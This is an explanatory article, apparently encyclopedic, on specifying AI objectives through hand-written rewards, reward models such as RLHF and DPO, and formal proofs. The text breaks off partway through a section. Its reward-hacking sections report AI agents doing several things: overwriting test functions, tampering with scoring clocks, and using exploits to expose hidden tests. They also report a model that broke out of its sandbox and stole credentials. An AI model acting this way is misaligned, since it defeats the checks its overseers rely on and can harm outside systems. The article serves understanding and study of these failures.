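# Specifying an AI system's objective: hand-written goals, reward models and formal specifications

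## What it means to specify an AI system's objective

An AI system's objective is the result its developers build it to produce. They can specify it in three main ways. They can write it themselves, as a score or a test. They can collect people's judgements of the system's work, train a second neural network, called a reward model, to predict those judgements, and use its predictions as the score. Or they can state the objective mathematically, so that they can try to prove something about the system or its output.

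In 2026 developers still use hand-written goals, reward models and formal specifications, sometimes on the same kind of task, although the methods date from different periods. In his notes *Debug Proofs Instead of Programs* (1985), the computer scientist John McCarthy argued that a program is a mathematical object, so people should prove that it meets its specification instead of trying it out on examples. He opened the notes by remarking that he had not given the talk since 1962. The reward model trained on human feedback is much newer, and *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) traces it to work from 2017.

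### Policies, reward functions and proxies

People specify a neural network's objective function and learning algorithm rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and the algorithm sets the network's parameters (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*). The result is a policy, a rule that gives the probability π(a | s) of each action a in each situation s. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text. A coding agent is a language model that can also edit files and run commands, so its situation also includes the files and the commands' output.

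A reward function R assigns a number to a state, an action, an answer or an outcome. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected total reward,

J(π) = E[R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(sₙ, aₙ)],

where the expectation runs over the situations and actions that arise when π is in charge.

The intended objective is what the people responsible for the system want it to achieve, whether or not anyone has written it down. Usually nobody can compute it, so training uses a measurable stand-in, called a proxy. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) defines the alignment problem as the gap between the two. In the paper's account, the proxy includes both the scoring rule and the situations in which developers apply it. A cow detector trained and tested on cows in grassy fields can have a good scoring rule and still miss a cow on sand. The paper's example of a task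 with no gap is proving a precisely stated theorem when a sound proof checker decides success.

### A program that must run faster and still work

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to speed up a slow program without breaking it. Agents are already good at this by the usual measures. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) compares 16 coding agents on 32 such tasks. Of the 512 programs they produced, 472 passed the correctness checks, and 346 of those also ran at least 1.25 times as fast as the baseline. Both parts of the intended objective, preserving the program's behaviour and reducing its running time, look easy to state, so the task is a fair test of each way of stating them.

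The hand-written version is a test suite with a timer. Call the old program f, the new one f′, the set of test inputs T, and the running time on a fixed workload t. A natural reward is

R(f′) = t(f) / t(f′) if f′(x) = f(x) for every x in T, and 0 otherwise.

A program that takes half the time scores 2. If the input is a single 64-bit number, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and the test suite might hold a thousand. A program that stores those thousand answers in a table and returns wrong answers for every other input would score very well. Scoring well on the proxy in a way that defeats the intended objective is called reward hacking. It happens often enough that *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026), another benchmark for this task, calls raw speedup unsafe as a score, since some of the largest gains came from shortcuts specific to the benchmark.

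Benchmark designers respond by hiding part of the test. The judge in *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026) times each program on fresh inputs drawn from secret seeds and returns only the speedup; it flagged 54 of 10,633 graded submissions for inspection. *SpecBench* (2026) counts a result as reward hacking when the program gets faster on the public tests but fails the hidden ones or gets no faster on them. Hidden tests are harder to game, but they are still a finite sample, and so still a proxy for the intended objective, though a better one.

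With a reward model, the company would show its engineers pairs of patches (proposed changes to the code) and ask which they would rather accept. A network learns to give the preferred patch a higher score, which becomes the reward. The network can detect problems that no test covers, such as code that the next engineer will be unable to maintain. But because it learns to predict the engineers' judgments, it can also reward patches with bugs they would overlook. *SWE-RM* (2025) presents a reward model that scores software agents' work without relying on unit tests. It reports that two scorers that were almost equally good at picking the best of several finished attempts could produce very different agents when used as the reward in training. A scorer that works well for choosing among finished attempts may therefore work poorly as a training reward.

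The mathematical version requires a proof that f(x) = f′(x) for every x. Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, had agents do this in Lean, a programming language whose small core program, the kernel, checks proofs mechanically. The agents produced a faster version with an accepted proof for 156 of 189 small functions. One of the original functions found the longest increasing subsequence of a list by trying every element both in and out, which takes 2ⁿ branches on an increasing list of length n. The agent's replacement fills in a table in on the order of n² steps and ran more than 4,000 times faster. The hard part was the proof, which had to connect each table entry to the original recursion. Most gains were far smaller, with a median speedup of about 1.12 times over all 189 functions. The trick with the thousand stored answers does not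 work here, because the equality fails at the first input without a stored answer.

### Specification and pursuit

An AI system can fail to do what people want in two ways, which need different remedies. The specification may not match what people want, or training may produce a system that pursues something else even though the specification is correct.

Hubinger and colleagues introduced the usual names for these problems. Outer alignment is the match between the training objective and what the programmers intend. They defined inner alignment as the match between the training objective and the objective that the trained model itself optimises, a definition that applies only to models that search among options for the one that scores best. Many writers now use "inner alignment" more loosely, for any trained system that keeps to its training objective in new situations. Dalrymple, Skalse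 and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, also distinguish a gap between what people specified and what they meant from a system's failure to internalise even a correct goal. Policy documents have a related split. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts defining a system's purpose under one heading and assessing whether the system works as specified under another.

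A toy example from Hubinger and colleagues shows how the second failure can occur even with a flawless reward. An agent learning to navigate mazes receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training happens to be red. The policies "go to the door" and "go to the red thing" therefore earn identical rewards in training, and more mazes of the same sort would not distinguish them. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, the two policies lead the agent to different places. When a system competently follows the wrong policy, researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

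The coding agent could fail in the same way. Suppose it uses a profiler, a tool that shows where processor time goes, and in every training project the function at the top of the profiler's list was also the true cause of the delay. The agent would then earn the same reward whether its goal was to shrink the top entry or to make the program faster. But in a project that spends most of its time waiting for a network, an agent with the first goal could skilfully rewrite the top function and leave users waiting just as long.

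If the Lean kernel accepts a proof that f and f′ agree, the company can trust that they do without knowing what the agent was pursuing. However, the proof covers only that property. The same agent might have copied the source code somewhere it should not be, and no theorem about f and f′ would rule that out.

### What a guarantee consists of

A guarantee is a claim that, if assumptions A hold, system S has property P, either with certainty or with a stated probability. Dalrymple and colleagues allow either a proof that covers all inputs or a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation.

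Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, make the conditional explicit for cyber-physical systems, meaning machines such as cars and robots under software control. Let m be the mathematical model of the machine, x the data and other material used in designing it, w the real machine and e the surroundings in which it runs. Then

(m, x) satisfies Ĝ, and (w, e, m, x) satisfies A ⇒ (w, e) satisfies G.

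Here Ĝ is the guarantee on paper and G is the guarantee in the world. A proof establishes only Ĝ. If A fails, the theorem is still true, but it no longer applies to the machine. Li and colleagues reviewed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 and found 321 guarantees resting on 423 assumptions. The papers rarely stated their assumptions about neural components explicitly, which is a problem for anyone hoping to apply these methods to systems that consist mostly of a neural network.

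We can identify the conditions on a guarantee by asking what it is about, which model it is relative to, how long it holds, and who checks the assumptions.

The first step is to establish what a claim covers. The proofs that Ye and colleagues collected are about particular programs, not the agent that wrote them, and they don't cover speed, which is still measured with a timer. The boundary is harder to draw for a whole system. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a stated use, for a company called RobotCorp and its AI coding agent. RobotCorp vouches for the agent as it has configured it and makes no claim about the underlying model. Such limits are part of the claim. A sample claim in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026)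 covers only text inputs from internal sources, with authorised employees as the users. Without those limits, the claim would be much stronger and would have no evidence behind it.

A proof can be valid even if the model it relies on is wrong. Ladkin (1996) recounts in *Limiting Program Verification* that an American early-warning system mistook the rising moon for a massive missile attack in 1960. Smith (1985) asked in *The Limits of Correctness* what a proof of that system's correctness would have meant. Such a proof could have been valid for a model of the sky that left out the moon, and the alarm would still have gone off. The coding example has a milder version of the problem. Few real applications exist in Lean, so Ye and colleagues first had agents translate programs from C, C++, Go and Rust, and checked the translations with tests. Across 40 translated programs, the Lean versions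 passed 16,345 of the 18,642 hidden tests that the originals passed. A later proof that the new Lean code matches the old Lean code does not fix the failures on the other 12 per cent of tests, where the old Lean code already differed from the original.

How long a guarantee lasts depends on its form. *AI Harness* (2026) considers an agent whose safety argument rests on assumptions that may fail at any step. If the chance of failure is at most ε per step, the chance of at least one failure in n steps is at most nε. With ε at one in ten thousand, this bound is 1 per cent over 100 steps, but over 10,000 steps it reaches 100 per cent and no longer limits the risk. A proof that two programs are equal does not weaken as steps accumulate, but it covers only those two programs, and editing either one requires a new proof.

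Outsiders can hardly check an assumption that the developer has not written down. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* is a good example of writing assumptions down. seL4 is a microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system, with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Its developers list what the proof takes for granted: about 340 lines of assembly code in the ARM version, about 1,200 lines of boot code, and hardware that works as the formal model predicts. They also state that their proof that secrets do not leak does not cover leaks through timing. They review the low-level code by hand and acknowledge that assumptions about the physical world always need validation by some means other than proof. By contrast, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's paper did not describe the system clearly enough for outside reviewers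 to tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or the model together with its tools, memory and guardrails. The reviewers also had to infer who might be using the system.

### Two senses of "formal alignment"

Writers use "formal alignment" for two projects. In the narrow sense, which comes from the alignment researcher Tamsin Leake, it means a formal goal together with a system that pursues it. A formal goal is a mathematical expression that defines what to pursue and leaves no term for the system to interpret. For example, a goal containing the word "harm" does not qualify until someone replaces the word with a mathematical definition. Leake's proposals aim for a goal that would lead to good outcomes however capable the system pursuing it became.

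In the broad sense, formal alignment covers any formal specification plus a proof that a system complies with it. The online sequence *Formal Alignment* tends towards this sense, since it seeks a statement of alignment precise enough to verify mathematically whether a proposed mechanism would achieve it. The programme of Dalrymple and colleagues does too, combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects and a verifier that certifies compliance. Such a specification can rule out a few disasters and leave everything else open, whereas a formal goal in Leake's sense has to be good enough to pursue without limit.

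The proved speedups involve a specified objective only in the broad sense. The equation f = f′ states what must not change, and the rest of the objective is speed, which a timer measures. Ye and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as their agent. It is a trained language model, and nobody has a formal expression of what it pursues.

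## Objectives written by hand

A hand-written reward function is usually a short program. Its developers can read every line, which nobody can do with a reward model, and anyone who runs it on the same patch gets the same score, apart from noise in the timer. People can also prove theorems about hand-written rewards, and one solves a practical problem in training.

### Giving hints without changing the goal

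An agent that gets a score only at the end of a long task learns slowly because most of its early attempts score nothing. Developers often add small rewards along the way, but these can backfire. In 1998, researchers rewarded an agent for progress while it learned to ride a bicycle, and it learned to ride in a loop that earned the reward indefinitely. A coding agent that earned a point for each newly passing test could similarly keep collecting points by repeatedly breaking and repairing the same test.

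Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which hints are safe. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be any guess at how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its reward. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes each reward count for a little less than one received a step earlier. The policies that were best under the original reward R are still the best under R + F. To see why, add up the hints over n steps, discounting each one:

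[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Every term in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to nothing as n grows. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy loses the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. (In tasks that end, Φ has to be zero in the final states.)

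Suppose Φ is the number of passing tests, γ is 0.99 and ten tests currently pass. An agent that breaks one test gets 0.99 × 9 − 10 = −1.09. Repairing it on the next step gives 0.99 × 10 − 9 = 0.9, or 0.891 after discounting, for a total of −0.199. An agent that leaves the code alone for both steps gets −0.1 and −0.099, which also total −0.199, so the agent no longer gains anything by breaking a test and repairing it.

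Ng, Harada and Russell also proved the converse, that any other kind of addition to the reward can make a worse policy earn the most reward, unless one knows more about the environment. The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace versions of the positive result back to 1975 and say that the converse depends on an assumption about which state transitions are possible.

By the theorem, the best policies under R remain the best under R + F, even if R rewards the wrong thing. If R gives a high score to a program that stores the thousand test answers in a table, then R + F does too, and good hints may only help the agent find the trick sooner. The theorem also applies only to the best policies, and training often stops well short of those.

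### What a reward cannot express

Shaping takes R as given, but a suitable R may not exist. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a single number the agent receives. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, examined this idea for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step. They defined a task in three ways, as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). Under each definition, they proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express.

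No Markov reward can express the goal "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) explains why. Under a Markov reward, each state has its own set of best actions, and any policy that always picks from those sets is optimal. If "always left" and "always up" are both optimal, then left and up are both best actions everywhere, so a policy that zigzags between them is optimal too. By the same reasoning, no Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy.

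The coding agent faces a similar problem if the company accepts either of two naming styles but wants one used throughout. A reward based on one file at a time cannot make both consistent styles optimal without also making a mixture optimal. The company can fix this by making the reward depend on the rest of the code, which is already part of the agent's state.

Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that takes an environment and a task and either returns a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. But they also prove a result that is harder to work around, which is that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments and still have no single reward that works in all of them. A company that wants one reward for every program its agent will ever work on may face this problem.

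Even in a small, fully known environment, the obvious reward can be slightly wrong. Abel and colleagues used a textbook grid with a goal, a fire and a 35 per cent chance of slipping sideways. They considered two policies acceptable, both extremely cautious near the fire. The usual reward, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, led to policies that did not quite match either one, while a reward generated by their algorithm produced an acceptable policy.

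Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, asked what a goal must be like for a Markov reward to capture it. They described a goal as a set of preferences over histories, and over lotteries between histories, and arrived at five axioms:

- Completeness: of any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
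- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by γ(t).

The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, from von Neumann and Morgenstern. They already guarantee a utility for each history, but a reward built from that utility might require the agent to remember everything that has happened. The fifth removes the need for memory. Preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there are a reward r and a discount γ such that

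u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where u(h) is the utility of history h and t·h is the same history with step t in front.

Some ordinary goals break these axioms. Suppose the company wants the largest expected speedup, provided that the expected share of inputs with wrong answers is at most 1 per cent. Option A gives a speedup of 1.5 with 1 per cent wrong, and option B gives a speedup of 3 with 2 per cent wrong. A is better because B breaks the limit. Now suppose each option is used only if a coin lands heads, and the program is otherwise left unchanged. The lottery with A has an expected speedup of 1.25 and 0.5 per cent wrong, and the lottery with B has an expected speedup of 2 and 1 per cent wrong. Both are within the limit, so the lottery with B is better, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues show with a similar example that such constrained goals can also violate continuity.

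*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward can encode only goals whose values are all comparable on one scale, a condition called completeness. Engineers who write a reward for both speed and readability therefore have to set an exchange rate between the two, even if they have none in mind.

These limits are mostly manageable for the coding agent. Its state contains a lot of information, and the reward from the earlier example avoids the problem with averages because it scores each patch separately, giving 0 to any patch that fails a test. Hand-written rewards fail more often because their authors left something out than because of these limits.

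### When the proxy leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a theorem about omissions. Its premises are:

- The state of the world consists of L attributes, each with a minimum value. People's utility U is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- The attributes compete for resources. A state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and also rises with every attribute. Once C(s) reaches 0, raising one attribute means lowering another.
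- The proxy contains only J of the attributes, with J less than L. It is continuous and rises with each attribute it contains.
- The system moves through feasible states and eventually pushes the proxy as high as it will go.

If this process settles in some state, every attribute that the proxy omits is at its minimum there. Otherwise the system could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes, and score higher.

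That may be harmless if the minimum is tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the conditions under which utility eventually falls below any given level. An omitted attribute must have a low enough minimum, and for every level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u must be compact. Loosely, the second condition means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.

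Their example is a system that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy contains only revenue and engagement. Suppose that the minimum of each attribute is 0 and that the system starts with little revenue or engagement. The arithmetic then runs as follows:

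| Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.5 | 6.5 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 13 | 18.6 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while utility rises at first and then falls below its starting point. A developer who stopped checking at the second row would conclude that the proxy was working. Something similar happens with learned rewards, where researchers call it overoptimisation.

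The premise about competition only partly fits software. The subsequence program described earlier got thousands of times faster and stayed correct because it had inefficiencies to remove. Once the easy gains are gone, further speedups tend to use more memory, make the code harder to read or remove safety checks. The theorem describes where optimisation ends up but not how soon, so it doesn't show that any particular speedup has done harm.

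Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is to stop the system from changing any attribute the proxy omits. Every gain in a suitable proxy is then a real gain, but they concede that protecting a large and unknown set of attributes is hard. The second is to let people replace the proxy at regular intervals. They advise putting the most sensitive attributes in the proxy, where an attribute's sensitivity is the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. In the first row of the table, revenue and engagement are seven times as sensitive as diversity and well-being, so the proxy is a good one. In the second row, all four are equally sensitive, and past that point the developers should switch to diversity and well-being.

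This remedy requires that the system not waste resources and that it change the world slowly enough for people to react. A wasteful system could do harm before anyone stepped in, for example by destroying diversity for a negligible gain in revenue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the process reaches the best feasible state when both remedies are combined, given some further assumptions about the shapes of U and C.

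### Tests and checkers in practice

Developers still write objectives by hand, including for the most advanced models. To train reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, developers favour tasks that a short program can mark. A coding task comes with unit tests, small programs that compare an output with the expected value, and a mathematics problem with a known answer and a checker. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses the number of unit tests passed as an example of a hand-written reward for a coding agent. The paper argues that a safe fixed objective would take an impractical amount of information to specify.

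A reward of this kind can go wrong quickly. In *Steering RL Training*, researchers rewarded Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for solving programming problems. The model could also earn the reward by writing code that overwrote the function that ran the tests. Nobody told or trained the model to do this, but it learned to within about 80 to 100 training steps in every run the researchers observed. In their evaluation, it did so 79 per cent of the time.

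Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, studied the same problem at the AI company Anthropic on a much larger scale. They trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models on 80 production environments (tasks with their workspaces and scoring programs) that they knew to be hackable. The model learned to exploit the scoring, and its behaviour then got worse elsewhere. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it broke out of its sandbox (its isolated workspace), stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. Before this training, the model never made unauthorised attacks. The trained model appeared well behaved when a test had no clear grader, so ordinary behavioural checks would have missed the problem.

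The researchers chose the environments for their flaws, so the experiment doesn't show how often normal training has this effect. They found no sabotage of research. Rogero (2026) reports in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that an earlier Anthropic study, from November 2025, did find that a model sabotaged safety research after learning to reward hack. Qi and colleagues tentatively suggest that reward hacking in training contributed to recent real incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and Rogero writes that they were apparently trying to cheat on tests they had been given.

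It is usually hard to tell from a pass whether the agent solved the task or exploited the test. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by telling agents to follow the written instructions and changing the tests to contradict them, so that an agent can pass only by cheating. The "one-off" version changes one expected value, and the "conflicting" version adds a test that contradicts an existing one.

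GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of the one-off tasks and 54 per cent of the conflicting tasks based on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in large software projects. It cheated on only 2.9 per cent of the one-off tasks based on LiveCodeBench, which consists of short programming problems. GPT-5 is a 2025 model, and it could edit the tests and submit up to ten times, so these rates do not apply directly to newer models or stricter set-ups.

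The wording of the instructions made a large difference. On conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92 per cent under a loose instruction to 1 per cent under one that told it to stop and explain any faulty test. The strict instruction still left o3's rate at 33 per cent, and on the SWE-bench tasks it lowered GPT-5's only from 66 to 54 per cent. In a 2025 experiment by the evaluation organisation METR, which Rogero reproduces, models reward hacked 80 per cent of the time both with and without "Please do not cheat" in the prompt.

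Giving agents an alternative to cheating may help. When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and flag a task for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54 to 9 per cent, and o3's from 49 to 12. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

Restricting access to the tests also reduces cheating. In the same study, hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them but left other tricks available. Hidden tests may add little to detecting cheating after the fact. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, found that a language model judge was highly effective in clear cases, and that held-out tests improved detection only minimally. Agents can sometimes uncover hidden tests, too. Rogero reports that GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits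 into its intermediate submissions to reveal them.

Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether the problem shrinks as models improve. The code-editor company Cursor found that more capable models generally cheat more, except among OpenAI's GPT models. Zhong and colleagues found a similar pattern, except among the Claude models. But *SpecBench* found less reward hacking in more capable models.

Cheating also distorts measurements of what models can do. METR estimates a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the human working time needed for tasks that the model completes half the time. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The horizon estimated from the same behaviour depends on how cheating is scored. METR normally counts cheating as failure, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats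 so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains, which gives about 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gives more than 270 hours. Discarding the affected attempts gives 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, as R&D World reported. METR considers none of these numbers a robust measurement.

### Changes that pass every test and still break the program

Some patches pass every test by manipulating the scoring, and a careful reviewer would reject them on sight. Zhong and colleagues saw some agents return an object that counts as equal to anything, so that every comparison succeeded, and others count the calls to a function and change the answer depending on the count. They also cite a METR report that o3 tampered with the clock function the scoring program relied on.

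Other changes look like ordinary optimisation, and an engineer might make them in good faith:

| Change | Why every test passes | What goes wrong later |
|---|---|---|
| Keep earlier results in a cache | Each test starts the program afresh | Users see old answers after the data change |
| Remove a lock between threads | The tests send one request at a time | Two simultaneous orders overwrite each other |
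| Drop a check on the length of the input | No test sends malformed input | An attacker can crash the program |
| Store numbers with fewer digits | The tests tolerate small rounding errors | Errors build up in long calculations |
| Stop waiting for the disk to confirm a write | No test cuts the power | A crash destroys work that users thought they had saved |

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, each row is an attribute that the proxy omits. Once somebody thinks of an attribute, the company can write a test for it. This is the remedy of updating the proxy, but the longer test suite will still omit something.

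A proof that the old and new programs give the same output for every input would rule out the change in rounding. It would also rule out the stale cache if the input includes the stored data. It would not rule out the problems with the lock and the disk write, because a function from inputs to outputs does not describe simultaneous requests or power cuts.

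## Reward models: how they are learned and what has been proved

An engineer reviewing a patch may object to a missing lock without having listed locks as a requirement. Reward-model tuning uses judgements like this to train a reward model, then adjusts a policy to score higher under that model. When the judgements come from people, developers call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

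Learning a reward model is attractive mainly because nobody has to write the objective down. People judge answers instead, which is often easier than specifying a good one. Wang (2025), in *Lecture 4 Post-Training and Safety Alignment*, notes that people struggle to put a number on an answer but are good at telling which of two is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write that comparisons are also often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

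### From comparisons to a tuned policy

Developers start with a language model, usually one they have already trained on examples of good answers. The model produces several answers to each prompt, and raters compare them. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT. Raters ranked K answers at a time, and OpenAI split each ranking into K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so a ranking of four answers gives six comparisons.

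The second step is to fit the reward model r, often a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. The usual assumption about how raters choose is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(B preferred to A) = σ(r(B) − r(A)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The function σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a 50 per cent chance, and a difference of ln 3 (about 1.1) gives 1/(1 + 1/3), or 75 per cent. Training looks for the reward model under which the raters' actual choices are most probable, which means minimising the loss

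L = −average of ln σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer)).

Suppose raters chose B over A in 75 of 100 comparisons, and let d be r(B) − r(A). The loss is then −0.75 ln σ(d) − 0.25 ln σ(−d). It is lowest when σ(d) = 0.75, which gives d = ln 3. Adding the same amount to both rewards would not change the loss.

In the third step, developers tune the policy π to maximise

E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref), where KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

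Here y is an answer, π_ref is the starting model and β sets the price of moving away from it. The second term is the KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for it: it keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto one high-scoring answer. The best policy for a given prompt is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

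where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for r and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise.

Suppose answer B has a reward ln 3 higher than answer A, but the starting model gives A nine times in ten:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
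|---|---|---|
| Reward r | 0 | ln 3 |
| Starting probability | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Starting probability × exp(r/β), with β = 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Tuned probability, with β = 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Starting probability × exp(r/β), with β = 0.25 | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| Tuned probability, with β = 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The starting model gives answer A nine times as often as answer B, but raters prefer B three times in four. With β = 1, the tuned policy therefore still gives A three times in four. A smaller β lets the reward outweigh the starting model. If the starting model gives an answer zero probability, so does the tuned policy, for any β.

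For a language model, Z is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute the optimum directly. Developers instead sample answers, score each with r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)), and adjust the policy to raise that score. Training therefore only approximates the optimum that the formula describes. Developers can also leave the model unchanged, draw N answers and keep the one with the highest reward. Wang describes this method as close to the best trade-off between reward and distance from the starting model. In the example, drawing 22 answers would produce B about 90 per cent of the time.

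### Tuning without a separate reward model

Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z.

The term β ln Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from another:

P(B preferred to A) = σ(β ln(π*(B)/π_ref(B)) − β ln(π*(A)/π_ref(A))).

With β = 1, the figures in the table give ln(0.25/0.1) − ln(0.75/0.9) = ln 3, the original difference. So the tuned and starting probabilities are enough to recover what the reward model contributed to the prediction. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), Rafailov and colleagues replace π* with the policy they are training and adjust it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. This needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. In their tests, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as existing methods at controlling sentiment,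 summarising and dialogue.

DPO recovers differences between rewards but not their levels. In the example, it would assign rewards of 0.92 to B and −0.18 to A, both 0.18 below the originals. The shift can vary from prompt to prompt. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a case in which keeping an engine has a true reward of 1.0 at low mileage and 0.2 at high mileage, but the recovered values are 0.24 and 0.30, which reverses the order. Similarly, comparing patches for the same program does not show which program most needed the work.

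The derivation also assumes that the policy can represent any set of probabilities. A real language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and answers, so raising the probability of one answer affects others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows how DPO can fail as a result, even with unlimited, perfectly clean data. For example, three answers might have rewards 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with one adjustable number θ might give them probabilities in proportion to e^θ, e^−θ and 1, so that all three are equally likely at θ = 0. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first answer and the third, DPO raises θ to favour the first, which lowers the probability of the second, the best answer. With β = 2 and only those comparisons, θ ends at 0.5. The best answer's probability falls from 33 to 19 per cent,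 and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.88. Tuning the same policy directly against the correct reward could not reduce the average. The paper proposes AuxDPO, a variant with extra variables, which did better than DPO in its experiments.

### How good a policy the comparisons can guarantee

Zhu and colleagues asked how far a policy learned from n comparisons can fall short of the best one. Their answer rests on three assumptions:

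- The model class is correct. The true reward is a weighted sum of d features of the prompt and answer. The features are known and fixed, and only the weights have to be learned.
- Raters choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts.
- The comparisons cover the features of the answers that the best policy would give.

Under the first two assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the fitted weights is at most a constant times

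√((d + ln(1/δ))/n).

However, this bound measures error only in the combinations of features that the comparisons tested. Elsewhere the weights can be badly wrong, as Zhu and colleagues prove with an example of four actions. We can present the actions as patches:

| Patch | Rewrites the core routine | Adds comments | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | −0.9 |
| 2 | Yes | No | −1 |
| 3 | No | No | 0 |
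| 4 | No | Yes | 0.1 |

All but one of the n comparisons are between patches 1 and 2, and the last is between 2 and 3. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the rater has a 27 per cent chance of preferring patch 2 there, although patch 2 is worse. If that happens, the reward model learns that rewriting the core routine is good, and a policy that takes the highest-scoring patch will usually choose 1 or 2, losing at least one point compared with patch 4. Further comparisons of patches 1 and 2 cannot correct the mistake because both contain the rewrite, so the expected loss stays above 0.1 however large n becomes.

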